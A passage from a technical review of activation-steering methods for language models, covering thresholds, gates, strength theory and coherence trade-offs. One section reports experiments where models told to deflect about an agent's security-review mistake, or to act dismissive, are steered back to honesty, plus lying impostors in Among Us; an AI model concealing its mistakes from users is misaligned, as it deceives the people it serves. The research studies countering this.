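Cheng and Amo Alonso tested the method on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They report that it reduced toxicity and negative sentiment about as well as rival methods and kept the text more natural, as measured by perplexity. I would not put much weight on the claim about naturalness, because in an earlier version of the paper they had people rate how natural 500 continuations were and found no correlation with perplexity. Activation addition had produced loops of repeated tokens, which people dislike but which score well on perplexity.

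The earlier version also contains examples where the guarantee held but the text became incoherent. In one, Mistral 7B was given an innocuous opening about the week's most unbelievable stories. With a toxicity limit of 0.3, it wrote a normal paragraph about climbing mishaps, but with a limit of 0.01, it wrote a few broken words and then a long row of quotation marks. Lowering the toxicity limit p from 0.3 to 0.01 moves the corresponding limit c from −0.8 to −4.6, so even the smallest shift into the allowed region can be large.

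### Is the nearest point the translation?

LiSeCo's condition doesn't require the meaning to stay the same, so we need a separate argument that it does. Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) give one for switching languages in *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models*. They start from the semantic hub hypothesis, which says that a sentence's activation is closer to its translation's activation than to the activations of unrelated sentences in the other language. From this they conclude that the nearest point in the target language's region preserves the meaning.

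This doesn't quite follow. The hypothesis compares sentences with each other, but the nearest point lies on the boundary of the region, where there may be no sentence. The translation could be well inside the region and off to one side.

Their evaluation is more careful than most. They had models continue short stories and counted an output as a success only if it passed three tests:

- A classifier identifies the text as being in the target language.
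- Its sentence embedding is closer to the story's correct ending than to an incorrect one.
- Its log-perplexity is at most two standard deviations above the average for unsteered text in that language.

The third test used an n-gram model, which relies on counts of short word sequences, to avoid a neural model's bias towards repetitive text. On most of the eight models tested, LiSeCo did at least as well as a difference-of-means vector, and it needed much less tuning. However, the meaning test is lenient, since a continuation unrelated to the story would pass it about half the time.

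### Past the threshold

LiSeCo stops at the limit, so a corrected activation is only just acceptable. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, go further. They fit a logistic regression to responses with and without a trait such as honesty, which gives a direction v of length one and a threshold τ where the classifier is undecided. A token's projection is ρ = h·v. If ρ is at least τ, the token stays as it is. If ρ is lower, one of two rules applies:

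- The target method moves the projection to a set level t: h′ = h + (t − ρ)v.
- The mirror method moves it across the threshold in proportion to its distance: h′ = h + 2α(τ − ρ)v.

Below the threshold, both are affine maps of the usual form Wh + b. In the table, s is the ordinary steering vector.

| Method | W | b | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiSeCo | I − vvᵀ | τv | tokens below τ |
| Target | I − vvᵀ | tv | tokens below τ |
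| Mirror | I − 2αvvᵀ | 2ατv | tokens below τ |
| Uniform | I | αs | every token |

Both new methods reduce to LiSeCo, the mirror method when α = ½ and the other when t = τ. At α = 1 the mirror method is a reflection, but it moves tokens in only one direction, unlike the reflection that turned cats into dogs and dogs into cats.

Suppose the threshold is 0 and the target level is 2, and three tokens have projections of −1, −0.1 and 3.

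| Before | LiSeCo | Target | Mirror, α = 1 | Uniform shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 2 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The uniform shift pushes the third token from 3 to 5, although that token needed no correction. The other methods differ most on the second token, which is only just on the wrong side. The mirror method barely moves it, while the target method moves it by 2.1, past a token at 1 that the target method would have left alone. So the target method has a jump at the threshold, and two almost identical activations on opposite sides of it can end up far apart.

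In their experiments, Herbster and colleagues used much higher strengths than this example uses, running the mirror method at an α of 3 or 4. An α of 4 would move the three tokens to 7, 0.7 and 3. They set the target level 24 or 36 standard deviations above the average for responses with the trait. This is less extreme than it sounds, because they measured the standard deviation on whole-response averages, which vary less than single tokens. It is still far beyond the limit in *In-Distribution Steering*, which stops at the edge of the range that target texts normally occupy.

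### Honesty and compassion under a hostile prompt

Herbster and colleagues tested whether steering Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B can restore a trait that the models were told to suppress. The instruction to suppress it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation. In the honesty test, the model plays an agent that made a specific mistake, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and the system prompt tells it to deflect when the affected user asks about the mistake. In the compassion test, the system prompt tells the model to be dismissive towards people in distress.

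A judge model scored the trait and the coherence of each response from 0 to 100. For honesty, the judge also received a statement of what the model had to disclose, so the honesty score partly measures content. For each method, Herbster and colleagues chose the layer and strength that raised the trait most while keeping at least 90 percent of the coherence of an unsteered model with a good system prompt. Each cell gives the trait score, then coherence.

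| Model and trait | Good prompt | Hostile prompt | Uniform | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, honesty | 93 / 95 | 24 / 94 | 75 / 89 | 77 / 87 | 62 / 89 |
| Llama, compassion | 81 / 94 | 25 / 88 | 78 / 87 | 75 / 91 | 71 / 95 |
| Qwen, honesty | 94 / 95 | 31 / 94 | 80 / 93 | 66 / 92 | 54 / 93 |
| Qwen, compassion | 83 / 95 | 20 / 91 | 71 / 95 | 77 / 95 | 78 / 95 |

All three methods raised both traits a great deal, but the mirror method closed only slightly more than a third of the honesty gap on Qwen, so "restored" overstates its effect there. Selecting tokens didn't make the steering stronger. The uniform shift raised Qwen's honesty by far the most.

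These figures come from steering every position, including the prompt. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the generated tokens, Llama's honesty fell to between 38 and 42 with all three methods. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from weakening the hostile instructions as the model reads them.

The honesty direction also worked on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Llama's score rose from 53.6 percent to 81.2 with the target method and 75.5 with the mirror method. The paper's main text gives only those two results, but the appendix reports that the uniform shift reached 77.1. On Qwen, all three methods scored between 76.0 and 78.8, with the uniform shift highest.

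What the threshold buys is less damage elsewhere. The clearest case is toxicity, a trait that Herbster and colleagues added after developing their methods. With a system prompt that told Llama to be abusive, the three methods raised its non-toxicity score from 19.6 to between 79 and 85. They then compared the steered model's answers to ordinary instructions with those of the unsteered model, where a win rate of 50 percent would mean no loss. The target method stayed between 44 and 51 percent across its whole range of strengths, and the mirror method between 49 and 53. The uniform shift was down to 37 percent at its lowest strength and to 6 percent at the strength that removed the toxicity. (They measured the win rates three layers later than the trait scores, so the two sets of figures don't match exactly.)

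### When neutral text falls below the threshold

The target method failed in one case, honesty steering on Llama, where it lowered accuracy on the MMLU exam from 82.2 to 65.8 percent. That is a drop of about 16 points, compared with about 13 for the uniform shift and only about 3 for the mirror method.

Herbster and colleagues trace this to the position of the threshold. They fitted it to honest and dishonest answers about past mistakes. An exam question is neither, so the fitting doesn't ensure that its tokens fall on the honest side, and on Llama many neutral tokens were around the threshold or below it. The target method moved each token below the threshold all the way to a level meant for very honest answers. The mirror method moved these tokens only slightly because they were close to the threshold, just as it barely moved the token at −0.1.

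On Qwen, the target method lost at most about 2.5 points on either trait. The failure therefore depends on where a particular model represents ordinary text, which an engineer can check in advance by running samples through it. AlphaSteer avoids the problem by including thousands of harmless prompts in the fit.

Herbster and colleagues had copies of Llama play Among Us, a game in which two impostors lie to the rest of the crew. Steering only the impostors towards honesty raised the crew's win rate from 49 to 95 percent with the target method and to 80 percent with the mirror method. They left out the uniform shift, arguing that only the other two methods restore honesty without measurable loss of ability, so any change in win rate must come from honesty. But their own exam scores show that the target method does reduce ability for this model and this trait. Some of the jump to 95 percent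 may therefore come from impostors who played badly, which makes the mirror method's 80 percent better evidence that honesty raised the win rate.

### Repetition over many turns

A side effect that is invisible in one answer can build up over a conversation. Herbster and colleagues had a steered model talk to an unsteered copy that played the user, for 5 turns in each of 20 honesty scenarios and 10 turns in each of 40 conversations with a distressed person. They measured how many sentences closely resembled one from an earlier turn and how many four-word sequences had appeared before. Both figures rise in any long conversation, so they need to be compared with those from unsteered conversations.

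The uniform shift caused the most repetition, followed by the target method and then the mirror method. In the honesty scenarios, outputs from the mirror method were about as repetitive as those from the unsteered honest model. In the compassion conversations, the uniform shift also increased repetition within single responses, with the share of repeated four-word sequences rising from about 4 to 18 percent by the ninth turn. Its outputs also became less coherent. The traits persisted with all three methods.

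A likely reason is that a uniform shift keeps pushing text that is already compassionate. By the fifth or sixth turn, most of what the model has written is compassionate, but every token still receives the full push, while the threshold methods have less and less to correct. Herbster and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they found that the uniform shift kept activations far beyond the normal range for the trait at every turn, and that the threshold methods kept them much closer to it.

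### The same push on different tokens

Herbster and colleagues' methods differ in both steering strength and choice of tokens, so their results can't isolate the effect of token choice. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) isolates it by fixing the direction, layer and strength, allowing each method to steer the same share of the generated tokens, and varying only the rule for choosing them. The simplest rule it proposes picks the tokens with the lowest projections on the target direction, which amounts to steering every token below a threshold set to give the allowed share.

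The table shows how steering Gemma 2 2B away from toxicity affected its answers to ordinary instructions. The last column is the share of steered answers that GPT-5 mini judged better than the unsteered ones.

| Tokens steered | Perplexity | Repeated three-word sequences | Preferred to unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 1% | – |
| All | 41.2 | 9% | 43.2% |
| Half, at random | 30.2 | 4% | 50.1% |
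| Half, where the model is least certain of the next token | 28.1 | 3% | 54.0% |
| Half, lowest projections | 24.5 | 2% | 57.1% |

Steering a random half of the tokens did less damage than steering all of them. Choosing the tokens with the lowest projections instead removed most of the remaining damage and changed the target property more. When Eshraghi and colleagues steered only a small share of tokens, their selection rules moved the target property two to three times as far as random selection did. All the methods used a repetition penalty during decoding, so the differences in repetition are probably smaller than they would be without it.

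A fixed threshold treats every token by itself and can't tell a brief dip from a steady drift. Eshraghi and colleagues' second rule adds a memory. It steers token t with probability

p₀ + κ₁e + κ₂ē

cut off at 0 and 1, where e is how far the current token falls short of a set level and ē is a running average of recent shortfalls. One stray token raises the probability briefly, while a passage that keeps falling short raises it for longer. With about half of the tokens steered, this rule achieved 89 to 92 percent of the effect of steering all of them when the aim was to add fear or sadness. It beat the plain threshold most clearly when the allowance was small. At larger allowances the two were close, and the plain threshold is simpler.

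### Gates for several properties at once

Steering two properties together makes a fixed strength riskier. An engineer may want answers in German that are also formal, but each vector moves the activations that the other was tuned for, and the two pushes add up on every token. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, replaced the threshold with a gate, a learned number between 0 and 1 that scales each steering vector for each token:

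h′ = h + Σ σ(gₐ·h + cₐ) sₐ

The sum runs over the properties a. During training, one penalty pushes the gates towards zero on activations that already have the desired property, and another discourages several gates from opening on the same token.

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, introduced a simpler gate without the σ, and Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, extended it to several properties in October 2026. For a single property, the map is

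h′ = h + (g·h + c)d = (I + dgᵀ)h + cd

where d is the steering direction. This is an ordinary affine map with no threshold, and it has the same structure as LEACE and AlphaSteer. The difference lies in how one finds g. Gurgurov and colleagues train it, at every layer, to make the model predict example texts that have the property. A penalty keeps the gate near the best constant strength, because without one it tends to shrink towards doing nothing.

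To combine interventions, they train the gates together with all the interventions switched on. They test 126 language-behaviour pairs on nine models. The score is the harmonic mean of ratings for the language, the behaviour and whether the text still answers the question.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Constant strengths, each tuned alone | 49.6 |
| Gates, each trained alone | 64.8 |
| Second gate trained with the first held fixed | 78.3 |
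| Gates trained together | 82.5 |

The constant strengths were not adjusted to each other, so the fair way to test the effect of context is to compare the first two rows, which show a gain of about 15 points. Training the gates together adds almost 18 more.

Gurgurov and colleagues also measured general knowledge with four multiple-choice benchmarks on two Llama models. Unsteered, the models averaged 70.7 percent. Steering one property with a gate lowered the average to 68.1 percent. With jointly trained gates, it fell further as properties were added, to 63.9 percent with two and 61.2 percent with three. Steering at constant strength lowered it much more, to 41.6 percent with two properties and 39.2 percent with three, not far above the roughly 31 percent expected from guessing.

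On Llama 3.1 8B, gates trained jointly steered more than gates trained alone. The two joint gates were strongly active on the same tokens far more often, and they more often had opposite signs, with one adding its property while the other subtracted its own. Neither a constant positive strength nor a gate confined between 0 and 1 can subtract a property.

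## How steering strength trades control against coherence

An engineer who uses thresholds or gates to choose which tokens to steer still has to choose how strongly to steer them. Steering too weakly leaves the text unchanged, while steering too strongly makes it incoherent. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) worked out how a language model's predictions should change as the strength α increases, using a model simple enough to solve exactly.

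### A model without layers

In the simplified model, every context (the text so far) has its own activation, which training can set freely. A single matrix turns that activation into scores for the possible next tokens. The model has no attention, normalisation or later layers. The vocabulary is divided into separate concepts, such as lowercase, uppercase and Greek letters. Each context contains tokens of only one concept, and a token is more likely after a context of its own concept than after a context of any other concept. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also assume that the model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly.

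They acknowledge that this simplification is unrealistic, since real contexts mix concepts and an abstract concept rarely corresponds to a fixed set of words. They use it to isolate the effect of α.

The steering vector is the usual difference of means. Only a matrix multiplication follows it, so adding α times the vector to an activation adds αM(z) to the score, or logit, of each token z. (It also adds a constant to every logit, which has no effect on the probabilities.) M(z) is the token's log-odds score:

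M(z) = average of log p(z | context) over contexts with the concept − the same average over contexts without it

A token that is 20 times as likely in contexts with the concept has a score of ln 20, or about 3. A token that is equally likely in both has a score of 0. The steered probability is

p_α(z) = p(z)e^{αM(z)} / Σ p(z′)e^{αM(z′)}

Steering multiplies the first token's weight by 20 at α = 1 and by 400 at α = 2. The denominator then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

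### Why a word becomes likelier and then rarer

Suppose a model can complete "The trip made me feel" with "fine", "happy" or "ecstatic". Their probabilities are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and their scores for joy are 0, 1 and 2.

| α | "fine" | "happy" | "ecstatic" | "happy" or "ecstatic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
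| 3 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.996 |

Steering towards joy first makes "happy" more than three times as likely and then nearly eliminates it. The slope of each curve explains this:

dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z)(M(z) − M̄)

M̄ is the average score under the current steered probabilities. A token gains probability as long as its score is above that average. But the average rises with α, because steering moves probability towards high-scoring tokens. In the example, the average reaches 1, the score of "happy", at α ≈ 2.25. Beyond that, "happy" loses probability to "ecstatic".

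Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that every token follows such a curve except those with the highest score, which only gain probability, and those with the lowest, which only lose it. Tokens outside the target concept have scores of zero or less, so they peak before any token inside it. There should therefore be a range of strengths at which the model favours the concept but can still produce several different words.

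That range depends on the prompt. If the three probabilities had started at 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, "happy" would have peaked at α ≈ 0.9. A strength that suits one prompt can be far too high for another, which is a reason to use adaptive methods that set the strength for each token.

The last column of the table shows the total probability of the target concept, which follows the S-shaped curve the theory predicts. Between α = 2 and α = 5 the total rises from 0.57 to 0.996, so someone who measured only the presence of joy would see steady improvement. But over the same range, the model goes from choosing almost evenly between two joyful words to using one of them nearly every time.

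Concepts that contain none of the highest- or lowest-scoring tokens eventually vanish from the predictions. (The paper's commentary has them returning to their unsteered probability, but the limit in its theorem is zero.)

### What a small push costs

As a measure of general damage, Taimeskhanov and colleagues use the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p for the token that actually comes next. Perplexity is the exponential of this loss. Near α = 0, they find that steering raises the loss by approximately

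½·Var(M)·α²

where Var(M) is the variance of the scores over the tokens the unsteered model would predict, averaged over contexts. There is no term proportional to α, because a perfectly trained model is at the minimum of its loss, where the slope is zero. The concept's probability does start to rise in proportion to α. At low strengths, then, doubling α roughly doubles the effect and quadruples the cost, so the first gentle push is the cheapest.

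For two equally likely tokens with scores of +1 and −1, Var(M) is 1 and the exact rise in loss is ln cosh α. At α = 0.5, the exact rise is 0.120 and the quadratic approximation gives 0.125. At α = 2, the exact rise is 1.32 and the approximation gives 2, so the approximation is accurate only for weak steering.

A real model isn't exactly at the minimum of its loss, so a tiny push in one direction could lower the loss slightly. But Taimeskhanov and colleagues saw the loss rise as steering strength moved away from zero in either direction, in every model they tested.

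This measure does not account for what the tokens mean, which is its main weakness for someone who wants to preserve content. If the two equally likely tokens are "wonderful" and "terrible", the rise of 0.120 may reflect the change of sentiment that the user asked for, but if they are "Tuesday" and "Thursday", the same rise means that the steering has started to change a date. An average over a large collection of text combines both kinds of change. Even perfect steering would raise this average, because a model steered toward cheerful text is worse at predicting text that is not cheerful.

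### What a very strong push does

In the two-token example, the loss keeps rising for as long as α does. In a real transformer it levels off, because of normalisation. After the last layer, the steered activation is

h + αv + R(α)

where R(α) is the sum of everything added by the layers after the steering. Each layer normalises its input, so what it adds stays within fixed limits however large α becomes. For large α, the term αv therefore dwarfs the other two. The final normalisation then removes the length of the activation and keeps its direction, which by now is almost exactly the direction of v.

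The earlier reviews show how completely a large α erases the input. The negative review started at (1, 3) and the positive one at (4, 6), and the steering vector is (3, 4). At α = 100, steering moves the reviews to (301, 403) and (304, 406). Rescaled to length one, both reviews and the steering vector are (0.60, 0.80) to two decimal places.

As α grows, the model's next-token probabilities approach the same values after every prompt, so its loss on ordinary text levels off. A flat stretch of the loss curve at high strength is therefore a bad sign, because the prompt has stopped influencing the output.

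### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen3 8B, and on twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics. To estimate how often a concept appeared, they sampled 32 completions of each of 12 prompts at every strength and used a judge model to classify each completion as containing the concept or not. They measured the loss on a million tokens of web text.

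The loss matched the theory best. In all the models, it was U-shaped around zero and levelled off at high steering strengths. As the strength increased, most of the tracked tokens rose and then fell in probability, while a few kept rising. These tokens were chosen from the most probable ones at α = 200, so the sample leaves out any whose probability had already fallen close to zero at that strength. Most of the concept curves were S-shaped.

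At α = 200, the words that dominated the output were usually related to the concept. Steering towards joy favoured "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", steering towards mathematics favoured "algebra" and "Pythagorean", and steering towards lying favoured words such as "thieves" and "truth". A model steered this strongly produces the concept's vocabulary, which is different from behaving accordingly, since repeating the word "truth" does not make a text deceptive.

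There were several exceptions:

- Steering an early layer gave erratic curves, and the words that took over often had nothing to do with the concept.
- Llama 2 was less regular than the other models, and lying was less regular than joy.
- At some strengths the most probable token was a hyphen or a full stop, so the text degenerated and the concept became rarer before it returned.
- The tokens that won at high strength had the most extreme log-odds scores only when the steering was at the last layer. This is unsurprising, because the theory has no later layers.

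One apparent exception arose because the judge counted words like "cold" and "sad" as evil when Gemma 3 1B was steered weakly towards evil. Stricter instructions for the judge removed most of this false early rise. Under the original instructions, the judge accepted any related word, even in a sentence that made no sense, so most of the text at the top of an S-shaped curve may be unusable.

### Amplifying a trait breaks the text sooner

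The curve is different when a judge rates the whole answer. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B towards and away from six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser" (defeatist). GPT-4.1-mini scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The coherence score is broader than fluency because it also covers whether the answer shows an understanding of the question.

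The table gives scores for single answers from Qwen, a humorous one about recycling household items and a defeatist one about what to tell a team after missing a deadline. In both cases, the system prompt already included an instruction to show the trait. Each cell gives the trait score, then the coherence score.

| α | Humorous | Defeatist |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88 / 78 | 54 / 90 |
| 1 | 91 / 46 | 89 / 71 |
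| 1.5 | 87 / 11 | 90 / 59 |
| 2 | 69 / 2 | 95 / 53 |
| 2.5 | 56 / 0 | 96 / 37 |

For the defeatist answer, the first step, to α = 1, raised the trait score by 35 points and lowered coherence by 19. Increasing α from 1 to 2.5 raised the trait score by only 7 more points and lowered coherence by another 34. For the humorous answer, even at low strength, steering added too little humour to justify the lost coherence, because the prompt had already produced nearly all of the humour. By α = 2, most of that answer is the word "like", and the humour score falls along with the coherence.

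The text loses content before it becomes gibberish. The unsteered answer covers plastic, paper, batteries, electronics and glass in a joking tone, with advice on each. At α = 1 the answer is still readable English about recycling bins, but jokes about Bruce Willis have replaced the advice on batteries and electronics. Random sampling may account for some of the difference.

In both models and for all six personas, coherence collapsed earlier and more steeply when Izawa and colleagues amplified a trait than when they suppressed it. Their explanation is that an assistant seldom writes like a villain or a stand-up comedian, so amplifying these traits pushes it towards text it rarely produces.

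The exact formula behind the quadratic law can account for the difference, but the law itself can't, because α² is the same in both directions. In the example with "fine", "happy" and "ecstatic", the loss rises by 0.53 at α = 2 but only by 0.13 at α = −2. Steering away from joy makes two already unlikely words even less likely, whereas steering towards it takes probability away from the word the model would normally use. This supports Izawa and colleagues' explanation, although they measured coherence and the formula concerns loss.

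### Scores that miss the collapse

The damage was easy to miss on standard tests. Accuracy on the MMLU exam changed by no more than 0.5 percent for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths where the text was already incoherent. Izawa and colleagues steered only the response tokens, so a one-letter exam answer may have left little to steer. However, Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that MMLU accuracy eventually declined as they steered more strongly towards evil.

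Perplexity was not a reliable warning of coherence collapse either. On Qwen, it rose by similar amounts in both steering directions, although coherence collapsed at a much lower strength in one. On Llama, it followed coherence more closely. Scores on IFEval, a test of whether a model follows instructions, fell modestly, and only at strengths above those where coherence had collapsed.

Three people checked the coherence scores by comparing pairs of answers, and they agreed with the judge about which was more coherent in 91.7 percent of cases. The comparisons were easy, because every pair set an answer that scored above 80 against one that scored between 10 and 30. The check shows that the judge can recognise a collapse in coherence, but not that it can rank two answers that score 75 and 80.

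### Steering three attention heads

Izawa and colleagues suspected that the usual steering vector includes many things besides the persona, because it is a difference of means computed in the residual stream, which carries the output of every earlier layer. They therefore looked for the part of the model where the persona arises.

An attention layer adds together the outputs of several heads. Izawa and colleagues first compared the persona vector before and after each layer's components. Its direction changed sharply at one attention layer, the 20th in Qwen and the 14th in Llama, and stayed nearly constant afterwards. Within that layer, they computed a persona vector for each head and took its dot product with the whole layer's persona vector. The same three heads stood out for every persona, except that hallucination in Qwen involved three heads one layer earlier. Switching off the top heads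 in the most important layers sharply reduced the traits, but switching off random heads did not.

They then added the persona vectors only to the outputs of those three heads. To compare this with steering in other places, they tried a range of strengths at each place, recorded the highest trait score they could get at each level of coherence from 80 upwards, and averaged those scores. The table shows three of the results for amplifying a trait.

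| Where the vector is computed and added | Humorous, Qwen | Defeatist, Llama | Hallucinating, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the whole layer | 17.8 | 40.4 | 26.4 |
| Residual stream after attention | 29.6 | 45.6 | 56.3 |
| Output of the attention layer | 28.9 | 50.6 | 36.3 |
| Three heads | 60.7 | 53.8 | 38.5 |

Six personas and two directions gave 12 comparisons for each model. Steering the three heads did best in 11 of them on Qwen and 9 on Llama. The three exceptions on Llama were amplifying evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The advantage ranged from a doubling for humour on Qwen to a few points for defeatism on Llama.

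A fixed matrix maps each head's output into the residual stream, so adding a constant vector to a head has exactly the same effect as adding another constant vector to the residual stream just after attention. Although Izawa and colleagues present their method as a question of where to steer, it is therefore ordinary addition with a better steering vector, one that contains only what three heads contribute to the persona. The method is easy to adopt because an engineer can compute the vector once and then use it like any other.

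Such a vector may be harder to find in larger models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 30B also have heads that specialise in style, but these heads are spread over several layers. The comparison measured traits and coherence, so it doesn't show whether an answer steered through three heads keeps more of the unsteered answer's content.

### Two recent sweeps

Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, found the same trade-off when Llama 3.1 8B wrote one question about a given topic and was steered towards one of seven question types, such as questions about consequences or evidence. As the strength rose, more questions were of the intended type, but the score for fluency and format fell. The score started to fall at lower strengths for questions about causes or evidence. Morise suggests that the unsteered model seldom asks these questions, which would fit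 Izawa and colleagues' explanation for their personas.

Requiring high-quality text can greatly reduce control. At its best strength, Morise's method produced a question about causes roughly 70 percent of the time. Among settings with an average quality score of at least 4.5 out of 5, the highest rate was 44 percent. Asking for that type of question in the prompt achieved 85.5 percent.

In *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026) steered a small Llama model between calm and stormy prose for an art installation based on Joseph Conrad's novella *Typhoon*. They tried 224 combinations of layer and steering strength, and the text was least coherent where control was strongest. They discarded every setting whose average coherence was 2.5 or less out of 5, because the probe that measured storminess could have given incoherent text a top score.

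Even with that filter, problems built up when the model kept writing from its own output. A judge found 65 percent of passages degenerate with ordinary steering and 50 percent without steering. Wei and colleagues had chosen the settings from single continuations, which can't show what happens after hundreds of them.

### Choosing a strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend a two-step search. An engineer first finds the highest strength at which the model still works, meaning that its predictions still depend on the prompt and haven't collapsed onto a few tokens. Among strengths up to that maximum, the engineer then picks the one that gives the most of the target property while keeping the loss of quality within a stated limit.

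The budget matters because people often would not want to use the strength that scores best. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) describes an effect that rises to a single peak as the strength increases, then declines. In some settings, the researchers did not choose the best-scoring strength because it did worse in their checks for side effects.

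*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) describes a two-stage search for the steering strength. The researchers first try whole-number strengths from 1 to 5 at two layers. Among the combinations with an average coherence of at least 75 out of 100, they keep the one with the highest trait score, then search around its strength in steps of 0.1. This takes little compute, but each setting is tested on only five questions, so a difference between neighbouring steps may be due to chance. Picking the best of many noisy results also tends to overstate how well the chosen strength works, so the engineer should measure it again on new prompts.

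Steering strengths are easier to compare when they are given as a fraction of the activation's length. Otherwise, an α of 2 is a different relative change for a short steering vector than for a long one, or in an early layer than in a late one. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, the additive methods use strengths from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, where 1 means adding a vector as long as the activation. The search for a strength can also cover how it changes during an answer. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes schedules that steer only the first few tokens or gradually reduce the strength.

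None of these rules limits how much meaning is lost, but such a limit is easy to add. In the emotion experiment by Yong and colleagues, a search without one would select α = 50, where the emotion score was highest. Requiring a consistency of at least 85 with the unsteered answers would change the selection to α = 10. The engineer should base that minimum on how well pairs of unsteered answers agree with each other.

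Limits on averages can also hide failures. An average coherence of 75 could mean that every answer scores 75, or that three in four are perfect and the rest are gibberish. Also limiting the share of incoherent answers would rule out the second case.

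## Whether an affine map is enough

Finding the right strength doesn't help much if the map has the wrong form. Nearly all the methods so far are affine, or affine on one side of a threshold, and a language model may be too complicated for such simple maps.

The case for affine maps is mostly practical. LEACE, mean matching, MiMiC and MidSteer have exact formulas, so they need no training. A difference of means can work with about a hundred pairs of texts, although estimating MiMiC's covariances takes far more. We also know from theorems exactly what each map does to the averages or covariances it was built to change.

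Some affine maps also cost nothing to run. Suppose part of a layer computes Vu + c from its input u, and an engineer wants to apply h → Wh + b to the result. Since

W(Vu + c) + b = (WV)u + (Wc + b)

the engineer can replace V with WV and c with Wc + b once, before anyone uses the model. This works for the output of an attention layer, where MidSteer acts, and for the normalised activation that feeds the final matrix of token scores. It doesn't work for a matrix applied to the whole residual stream between two layers, because most of the stream skips past the layer and meets no weights that could absorb W. A constant vector causes no such trouble, since it can go into the layer's own offset c.

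### What a nonlinear classifier still finds

LEACE and mean matching give guarantees only against linear classifiers. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) steered last-layer activations of Qwen2.5 7B on toxic and harmless prompts, then trained new nonlinear classifiers to tell the two groups apart. Accuracy was 86.8 percent before steering, where chance is 50 percent, and 71.3 percent after MiMiC. It rose to 99.2 percent after mean matching, so mean matching had made toxicity easier to detect. This is probably because shifting only one of the groups leaves a trace of the shift, which is the explanation EleutherAI gave for *Oracle LEACE*.

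Simai and colleagues replace the affine map with an autoencoder, which is a pair of small neural networks. The encoder e compresses an activation h into a code z, and the decoder d rebuilds h from z and the label c (here, toxic or harmless). Training minimises the average of

‖h − d(z, c)‖²

plus a penalty on any statistical dependence between the code and the label, linear or not. The penalty pushes the label out of the code. The reconstruction error keeps everything else in, because the decoder receives the label separately but has to get the rest from the code. To steer, they decode with the other label, c′, which gives d(e(h), c′).

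If reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the label, this method provably produces exactly the activation that the same content would have had with the other label. The proof assumes that content and property are independent, which isn't true of the toxicity data, where the topic of a prompt alone predicts its toxicity with 71.4 percent accuracy. No method can reduce the accuracy of predicting toxicity much below that without damaging the topic.

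The autoencoder left toxicity detectable at 77.1 percent, which is worse than MiMiC. Simai and colleagues reply that anyone who knows MiMiC's formula can invert it, which raises detection back to 84.9 percent, whereas the autoencoder's compression has no inverse. Invertibility matters when hiding someone's gender from an adversary, but much less for steering, because there is no reason to expect the later layers to compute the inverse. It also isn't a weakness of all affine maps, since LEACE is affine and its projection can't be inverted.

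### The autoencoder on generated text

On generated text, the version in the theorem failed. Replacing each activation with its decoded version raised perplexity from 3.44 to 2,807, and encoding and decoding without changing the label did similar damage. Simai and colleagues therefore keep the original activation and add only the difference between two decodings:

h′ = h + β[d(e(h), c′) − d(e(h), c)]

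Errors that the two decodings share cancel out. With perfect reconstruction and β = 1, this would be the same as the original map, but the reconstruction is far from perfect (the perplexity is 2,807). So the version that works in practice doesn't really have the guarantee.

The model continued each of 1,000 prompts by 20 tokens, using greedy decoding. The table compares methods at strengths where the continuations were about equally similar to their prompts. Each cell gives toxicity, then perplexity. Without steering, toxicity was 0.163, perplexity was 3.44 and similarity was 0.39.

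| Method | Similarity about 0.35 | Similarity about 0.30 | Similarity about 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean matching | 0.095 / 3.74 | – | – |
| Activation addition | 0.076 / 4.03 | 0.047 / 4.98 | 0.029 / 6.60 |
| MiMiC | 0.078 / 3.94 | 0.034 / 5.28 | 0.018 / 7.66 |
| Autoencoder | 0.074 / 3.81 | 0.037 / 4.77 | 0.018 / 6.86 |

At similar toxicity, the autoencoder's perplexity is 3 to 10 percent lower than MiMiC's. This gain is modest and comes from a single run. Greedy decoding was also sensitive to hardware, as 232 of the 1,000 unsteered continuations changed when the same model ran on a different type of graphics processor. For changing gender in Llama 2 7B's text, plain addition did about as well as the autoencoder, with a perplexity of 2.36 against 2.46.

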